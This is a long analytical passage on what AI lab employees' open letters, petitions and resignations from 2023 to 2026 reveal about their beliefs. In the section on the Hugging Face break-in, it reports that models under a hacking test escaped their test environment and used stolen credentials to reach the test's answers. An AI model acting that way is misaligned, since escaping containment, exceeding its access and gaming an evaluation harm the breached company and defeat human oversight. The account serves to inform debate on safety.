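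The letter shows less devotion to Altman than these messages do. Its signers demanded his return but did not praise him or deny that he had misled the board. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reported that weekend that some employees had seen his commercial plans as a betrayal of OpenAI's mission. Some of these critics must have signed the letter, unless all of them were among the 20 or 30 employees who declined.

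Murati, the most prominent signatory of the letter, had helped to build the case against Altman. She testified that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he created chaos, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had listed similar complaints in a document in September 2022. In her testimony she stood by her concerns, which she described as entirely about management, but she had wanted Altman to stay.

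Almost all the staff had a financial reason to want Altman's dismissal reversed, but this is a weaker explanation for their threat to leave. Their equity might have lost most of its value if they had moved to Microsoft, so they would have benefited financially from the threat only if the board gave in or Microsoft covered the loss. Employees told Business Insider in December 2023 that hardly anyone had wanted to work for Microsoft. One of them said that long-serving colleagues with the most equity at stake had drafted the letter, which suggests that the organisers hoped they would not have to leave.

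Nobody has published how many units each employee held or when each person signed, so outsiders can't check whether the largest holders signed earliest. Sutskever is an exception because the lawsuit exposed his finances. He testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity that weekend. This is believable because he had already put $4 billion of his own at risk by voting to dismiss Altman, though he may not have realised it. Keach Hagey wrote in the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025) that Sutskever had expected the employees to cheer. He corrected this under oath, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

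The best-documented signers said they acted because they feared the company would collapse. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter and changed his vote because the instability might destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Murati testified that she supported Altman's return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

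They had good reason for this fear. On the Sunday, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million, and that Microsoft had so far delivered only a fraction of the cash it had promised. Microsoft could now hire the staff and withhold the rest of the money. Nadella, too, testified that he was very concerned the employees would leave en masse, according to California Insider.

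The fear was also partly self-fulfilling. An engineer willing to work under Shear would still not have wanted to be one of only fifty employees left. Each new signature made a mass departure more likely, which gave those who hadn't signed more reason to do so. Toner argued in a May 2024 podcast interview that staff had heard of only two possibilities, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company, when there were others.

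Toner had made matters worse with a remark to executives. Sutskever confirmed under oath that when they warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Her reply is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, because the directors owed their duty to humanity and not to the company's survival. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but thought it definitely wasn't true that weekend. To employees, it meant that a director might accept the loss of their jobs.

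The directors' silence about their reasons angered people. In their Sunday statement, they accused Altman of a "lack of transparency" that had kept them from supervising the company, but they still gave no examples. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them either and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Even Shear reportedly told associates that he would leave unless the board documented its reasons.

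Yet Sutskever and Murati, the two signers who knew the reasons best, still signed. Sutskever had written the reasons down, and Murati had supplied much of the material. In the early hours of Monday she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". The letter's conditions also don't fit a group that mainly wanted an explanation, because publishing the 52-page memo on Monday afternoon would not have met any of them. A detailed account on Friday might have changed what the other 700 believed before they chose a side, but by Monday it was probably too late.

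Hagey reported that the directors stayed silent partly because they felt they couldn't reveal that much of their evidence had come from Murati, whom they were relying on to calm the staff. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her own part in the decision.

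Pressure from colleagues is harder to measure, but there is some evidence of it. The employee who spoke to Business Insider said the drafters called colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. Over the weekend, hundreds of employees had posted hearts and the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online, so anyone who stayed silent was easy to notice. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", though her account was secondhand.

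Toner said in the podcast that many employees feared retaliation if they opposed Altman. She also mentioned the coming share sale, affection for their teams and belief in their work, so even the signers' main opponent did not think that fear alone explained their behaviour. The early count limits how much pressure can explain, since about 500 people, some 65% of the staff, had signed by breakfast time in California. Under Kuran's model, we would expect reluctant signers mainly among the 240 or so who signed later, when refusing had become conspicuous and signing carried little risk because OpenAI could not dismiss two thirds of its workforce.

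Fear of collapse seems the best single explanation for the letter, because it explains why Altman's friends, his critics and a director who had voted against him all signed. Loyalty probably came first, because it led to the early resignations that made a collapse plausible. It is impossible to say how much of the fear was about money, because a collapse would have destroyed people's work, their teams and their profit participation units at once.

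### The limits of the board's power

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. Its rules let a majority of directors remove a fellow director by written consent, without a formal meeting, and WilmerHale later accepted that the directors had acted within their authority. McCauley testified that the structure was designed to resist investor pressure.

The directors had no one willing to run the company on their terms. Toner testified that Murati did not want the job unless the board could make the decision look legitimate. Toner thought only Murati's support could do that. Two other candidates reportedly refused. Shear accepted, but his appointment prompted dozens more employees to announce they were leaving.

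The staff's threat was strong because they could move together to Microsoft, which had the computers, a licence to OpenAI's technology and the money to pay them. Several hundred people could expect to continue nearly the same work under the same managers. Hirschman's point that managers listen to people who can leave applies especially strongly here. DeepMind's researchers were also hard to replace in 2026, but no company had offered to hire all of them at once. Without Microsoft's offer, OpenAI's employees would have had to find 700 separate jobs, and the directors might have waited to see who actually left.

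Fortune (2023) reported that an unnamed OpenAI lawyer also pressured Toner, telling her that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once and the company fell apart. Toner rejected this argument, which would have been stronger at an ordinary business.

Employees had little say in who replaced the old board. Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Nadella rejected one name, and Scott answered another with a "strong no". A Microsoft executive later testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but Microsoft still influenced the choice because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and had just seen that its own staff could move there.

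Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Staff had asked in the letter for a "qualified" board without saying whether its members should know anything about AI safety. So a handful of executives decided what kind of board OpenAI would get after 700 people pressed for a new one.

### Why the letter says little about safety

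On the day of the letter, Fortune (2023) reported that Shear had publicly denied that the board removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the reason was a lack of trust. In later testimony, she again described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

Directors who can't trust the chief executive can't easily supervise safety. Toner said in a podcast, and later under oath, that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman regarded ChatGPT as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Toner also said in the podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment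 "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

One disputed episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the dismissal. Murati testified that Altman had misled her about the model's safety review, according to Particle News. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo based only on her account. He admitted under oath that he had not asked the lawyer involved and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

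Few of the people who signed the letter could have known any of this, because they had not seen the memo and the directors had refused to describe it. Their signatures therefore aren't evidence of whether Altman misled Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, or whether OpenAI was taking adequate care with its models. Even people who did know could have signed while having serious worries. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety research with Sutskever, publicly called on the board to resign that Monday. Six months later he resigned from OpenAI, warning that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

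## Petitions addressed to governments

OpenAI's staff could threaten their board in 2023 because the company would have been worth little without them. Employees have no such leverage over a government, so a petition to a governor or president has to persuade. In the largest of these petitions, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier labs, joined by some of their bosses, asked the US government to prepare for a time when the world might need to slow AI development. In earlier, smaller letters, current and former staff had often asked the government to act against a company's wishes.

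### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, a week before the petition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the models used an unknown flaw to get from a closed test environment onto the open internet, then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to reach the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

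Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reported that Altman called this the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model. The shock probably helps explain why so many people signed within a day.

Hugging Face explains the request less well, because the signers did not mention it in their statement and their main concern was AI that does AI research. Anthropic had already disclosed on 4 June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

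### What the signers asked for

If AI systems take over designing their successors, each generation could build the next one faster than people can check it. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They thought that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

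They did not ask anyone to slow down now. They also did not specify which tools the world needs, who would control them or how much danger would justify using them. Nolan reported that some experts favour something like nuclear arms control, in which each side can verify that the other is keeping its promises.

People with different views could therefore sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't know whether it would ever be necessary to slow AI down, but that having no plan would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Outsiders can't see these differences from the signature count. The personal comments on the petition's website are more informative, but there were only 76 when the site listed 1,171 signers.

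Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement was far too mild. He wanted it to call for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought many fewer people would have signed if the statement had included the word "stop". If he is right, so many people signed partly because the statement was carefully worded.

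The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

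On the first evening, there were 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, according to a count published by Mowshowitz. The signers made up about a tenth of Anthropic's workforce but only about 3% of OpenAI's. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that progress might one day become so fast that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Although the employees signed as individuals, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios.

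CNN asked Google and Meta about the petition. Meta declined to comment and Google had not responded, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international standards body for new models.

### Zuckerberg's objection and the charge of self-interest

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against a slowdown in The Wall Street Journal as the petition came out. He set out his case at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he signed on 10 August. He thinks the greatest danger is that a few institutions will control superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than today.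 He also warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign labs get ahead.

Zuckerberg also drew a different lesson from the Hugging Face incident. He pointed out that the company had relied on openly available models to repair its systems, and concluded that widespread access to such models makes everyone safer.

His position is closer to the petition than it first appears. He wrote that if self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour, the labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately". They would struggle to do that at short notice without some of the tools the petitioners wanted. His worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, because whoever runs those tools would have great influence over the technology, and the petitioners did not say who that should be. But a company trying to catch up with the leaders also has commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown.

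Other critics suspected the leaders' motives. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) mentions academics and practitioners who thought the leading companies were losing ground and wanted regulators to change the rules. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, told the labs in September to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that he preferred product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, to a system of government approvals.

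The suspicion is reasonable because a slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead when it starts, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a reason to want predictable rules. Nolan reported that the administration had held up releases by both companies that summer with little transparency.

But OpenAI also signed an open letter that July supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which compete with its paid products. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Willison noted that Anthropic wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of a model on another model's output. Anthropic cited the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks, and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A crackdown would still make it harder for competitors to copy Claude.

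Sacks's challenge has a weakness too, because a lab's refusal to slow down first doesn't prove that it was bluffing. If two labs would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would do worst by slowing down alone, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Even a lab that sincerely wants a joint slowdown will then keep racing until it has an agreement. But the labs can prepare for one without Washington. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, signed the petition and added that he would like the labs to start designing mechanisms for a joint slowdown voluntarily.

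### Washington's response

Trump floated further controls on AI after the incident and the petition, Semafor reported. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was less receptive, saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. Four days later, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, even if that meant somewhat less growth for them, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

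On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

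The petitioners had asked for international tools to slow development. In the accord, the companies instead promised to police themselves, which is closer to what Sacks wanted. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Without China, an international effort could do little about the competitive pressure that worried the petitioners.

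The accord is also hard to attribute to the petition. Basu described the accord as a response to a series of safety failures, which would have put pressure on the White House even without the petition.

### Letters that contradicted the companies

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes such as biological attacks, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic had criticised an earlier draft but concluded after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it.

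An OpenAI researcher who signed was publicly contradicting the company, while an Anthropic researcher who signed was going only a little further than management. The signers were mainly concerned about safety, warning that the most powerful models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering how risky their use was.

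In April 2025, former OpenAI employees opposed a restructuring plan that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. Twelve of them asked the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees and more than 20 other people asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the plan. Five former employees took part in both efforts, according to Goldman (2025) in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, bringing the total to 16.

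OpenAI answered that its nonprofit would become stronger, and that the business would have a structure like Anthropic's, "where some of these former employees now work". The remark implied that the former employees might be helping a competitor. The open letter's organisers replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed it worked at Anthropic.

Former staff risk less than current staff when they criticise a company. Their knowledge was less current, but that mattered little in this dispute because they were arguing from OpenAI's founding documents and the promises that had attracted them to the company. Financial self-interest is a poor explanation for their views, because the restructuring was going to remove the cap on profits, and any of them who still held OpenAI equity were opposing a change that could make it more valuable.

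In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general, who later attached their own conditions. Musk and a coalition of Californian charities and labour groups had also applied pressure, so no one can say how much the former employees contributed. But the former employees had petitioned officials who had to approve the plan and could therefore demand changes to it. The *Pacing the Frontier* signers had no comparable decision to influence.

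| Action | Companies' position | Current staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter for SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic cautiously favoured it; xAI's owner supported it | Some of the 100-plus signers | Governor vetoed the bill |
| Court brief on OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI defended its plan | None of the 12 | OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control |
| Letter to attorneys general, 2025 | OpenAI defended its plan | None of the nine former OpenAI staff | Officials won conditions on a revised plan |
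| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it; Meta's chief executive opposed a slowdown; Google had not responded to CNN | 1,171, all listed as employees | Voluntary accord; Trump rejected cooperation with China |

### How management's support changes the evidence

Employees risk less by signing a petition that management supports, so people who are less worried will sign it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of employees who think the danger is serious would sign against their company's wishes, compared with 0.5% of those who don't. A worried employee is then ten times as likely to sign as an unworried one. If the company approves, the shares might rise to 30% and 10%, making a worried employee only three times as likely to sign. If an employee initially seemed 50% likely to be worried, then by Bayes' rule their signature should raise that estimate to 91% in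 the first case, but only to 75% in the second.

A boss's approval can also put pressure on staff to sign. Little suggests strong pressure at Anthropic, where only one in ten employees had signed by the first evening even though the chief executive had. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, nearly everyone signed the letter supporting Altman within a day or so. But the low share at Anthropic is not evidence that the rest disagreed, since many may not have seen the petition by then.

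Zhao's signature is stronger evidence of his own beliefs than a typical signature from an Anthropic employee, because his chief executive was publicly arguing the other side. Even so, a chief scientist is hard to replace and can probably disagree openly at less risk than a junior engineer at Meta.

An executive's signature provides different evidence from an employee's. Amodei didn't have to defy a boss to sign, but he knows more about Anthropic's models and plans than almost any employee. He was also admitting that systems like his company's might escape human control, which could frighten customers and invite regulation. That autumn, according to Basu, Anthropic's draft prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although companies preparing to sell shares have legal reasons to list every serious risk.

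Executives may benefit from such admissions too, because a product that could endanger humanity sounds powerful. The statement that AI research may soon be largely automated could attract investors as well as alarm regulators. It is still useful evidence of what the leading companies expect, especially because senior scientists at four competitors endorsed it.

The 2026 petition is weaker evidence of what the companies would accept. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The following year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Because the petition proposed no particular rule, OpenAI committed itself to very little by supporting it.

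## Resignations over safety

Anthropic's staff risked little by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, since their chief executive had signed it too. Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company to issue a blunter warning and gave up the shares it had promised him. People had been leaving frontier labs over safety since 2020, but they differed widely in what they knew, how much they said and where they went next.

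| Who left | Position | Main public claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020–21 | Vice president of research, and other senior staff | No specific accusation at the time | Founded Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | Chief scientist | OpenAI will build safe AGI | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-head of long-term safety research | Safety had lost out to products | Joined Anthropic |
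| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Senior policy adviser | He could achieve more from outside | Independent policy research |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | The world is in peril from several crises | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher on pricing and safety policy | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead to manipulation | Published an essay |
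| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Researcher who trained models | The labs are gambling with people's lives | Left the industry |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Lead writer of safety reports | The company's culture is too careless | Published an essay |

### The group that founded Anthropic

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. Several senior colleagues left around the same time, and OpenAI said they were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The group founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust.

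Some of the group had built GPT-3, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, so they knew the company's work well. But they did not publicly accuse OpenAI of specific misconduct when they left, so outsiders had no allegations to check. Their departure also removed possible successors to Sam Altman. When OpenAI's directors needed new leaders in November 2023, they discussed a merger with Anthropic.

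Anthropic's current value of more than a trillion dollars doesn't prove that its founders left for money, because in 2021 the company had no product and could easily have failed. But founders usually own a much larger share of a new company than they would have earned as employees of an established one, so either ambition or worry about safety might have led a researcher to leave.

A researcher's motives are also unclear when she joins a competitor, because the move may pay better. Suppose she forfeits $2 million in unvested shares at one lab and receives $3 million in shares from another. She gains $1 million by leaving, and a colleague with no worries about safety would have the same financial reason to go. Her choice of employer would be stronger evidence of her motives if she had turned down a better offer elsewhere, but outsiders rarely see the offers.

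The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Some may have moved because they preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, and others because its valuation was rising fast.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips. Leike called 20% "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

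OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was vaguer than it sounded. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company later had five times as much, the pledge would amount to 4% of the total. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the research problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that work outside the Superalignment team counted. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or almost everything in the fourth year.

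Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Five of the six said the shortage worsened after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost its most influential advocate. One said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the fight can't have caused it.

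Leike posted only "I resigned" on 15 May 2024 and gave his reasons two days later, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups.

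Leike knew first-hand what his team had requested and received, and Kahn's sources supported his account within days. The sources were anonymous, though, and some may have been team members with the same grievance. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. If the company had planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, but the promise would have been hard to keep after the team was gone.

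Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development more than theoretical ways to control future ones. These priorities are defensible, but they were a change from those OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

Sutskever left in the same week and wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Six months earlier, he had accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. His farewell is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because he owned billions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares and the company's exit agreements threatened the shares of former staff who criticised it.

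The legal scholar Peter Salib concluded from the two departures that the company had stopped taking safety seriously (*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, 2024). Leike's resignation supports that conclusion better than Sutskever's, since Sutskever had tried and failed to remove his boss. Leike's motives are a little less clear because he moved later that month to Anthropic, which benefited from criticism of OpenAI. But the move does not weaken his claim about computing power, which other people had confirmed.

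### Leaving to speak more freely

Miles Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years and advised it on how to prepare for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he said he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and that OpenAI had offered to support his work, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. He also wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either.

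Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, treated Brundage's exit as one of a series. OpenAI disbanded his team at the same time, but Brundage did not accuse the company of recklessness. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported that his colleague Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards and gave both his departure and the end of the team as reasons. Counting the two resignations as independent judgments would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

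Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. He wrote that the "world is in peril" from a series of connected crises as well as AI, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026). Synthetic-site.pages.dev's *The Safety Exodus* quotes him as adding that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said this of himself and society as well as Anthropic, and gave no example.

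Sharma ran a safety team, so he probably knew a good deal about Anthropic's precautions, but outsiders can learn almost nothing about them from his letter. Later that month Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could show beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. Sharma did not link his resignation to that change.

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on pricing and early safety policies, resigned the week the company began testing advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. She thought that advertising built on people's private conversations could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand", according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). She expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's own rules but worried that the company would later have strong financial reasons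 to loosen them.

OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that week. Intelligibberish called it the second safety team OpenAI had dissolved in under two years, but it was the third if Brundage's team counts.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires general abilities from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He considered their safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, though Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems.

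The whistleblower told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its staff had to stay for six before any shares vested. He could have kept the first instalment by waiting two more months. Anthropic was already preparing its stock market listing, which took place ten weeks after he left. Greed is a poor explanation for his posts. He still held shares in OpenAI, but someone who wanted to make those shares more valuable would have criticised only Anthropic.

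Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but much weaker evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Mills called him a whistleblower, but Coxon revealed no hidden document or event, and most of his experience was at OpenAI.

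Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that staff really believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem.

The 10% figure is a personal forecast that nobody can check. But Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, is in a position to know whether it has a plan, so his admission that it doesn't is the most useful evidence to come out of the affair. He only partly agreed with Coxon, who thought Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, whereas Hubinger thought it was trying its best.

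According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building AI. The blogger concluded that Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts, which seems largely right. Both considered the technology very dangerous, but Coxon did not think competition justified working on it.

Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) noted that sceptics had long suspected AI companies of talking about catastrophe to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that such talk was a "marketing stunt". The suspicion is less plausible for Coxon, who had just given up his shares, than for executives. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, but all three may have already expected very powerful AI when they joined a lab, which would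 bias their judgement.

By 13 September the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to paddo. Leike's warning was easier to check, because he had made a specific accusation about his own team.

### The effect in legislatures

The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were backing another bill, which would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that created a catastrophic risk. Cruz's support was surprising because he had spent the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

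The News International credited Coxon's posts and Hubinger's confirmation of them with prompting the senators' bill. But its report came only four days after the resignation, so the senators had probably been working on the bill already. Congress had also seen OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The resignation may have made it easier for politicians to act on concerns they already had.

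Coxon's influence is easier to see in New York. City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), three of the companies agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. Menin had also proposed giving whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of any fines the city recovers.

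### David Robinson and trial and error

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he announced that he had resigned after three and a half years because the culture was "broken", a charge he repeated to NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

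Robinson objected to *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. His main example was the break-in at Hugging Face. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that a single mistake could not cause a disaster. Сизов added that Robinson saw the same faults across Silicon Valley and did not simply blame Altman.

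OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. Iterative deployment also has a serious argument behind it. Engineers know many of the ways a nuclear reactor can fail, but AI developers often discover a model's faults only when people use it, so they might learn very little if they waited until they understood every fault. Robinson's objection becomes stronger as the possible failures get larger, because developers can learn from a mistake only if they can recover from it.

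Robinson's resignation followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, but TechCrunch's account of it did not connect the two events. Some readers were more interested in his money, and one proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold (ifanr, 2026, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信*). Such disclosure would help outsiders judge how much the person gave up by leaving. On a typical four-year vesting schedule, Robinson would already have owned seven eighths of the shares in his first grant. But being rich would not make him wrong about safety procedures, and having enough money may have made it easier for him to speak.

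### Which claims held up

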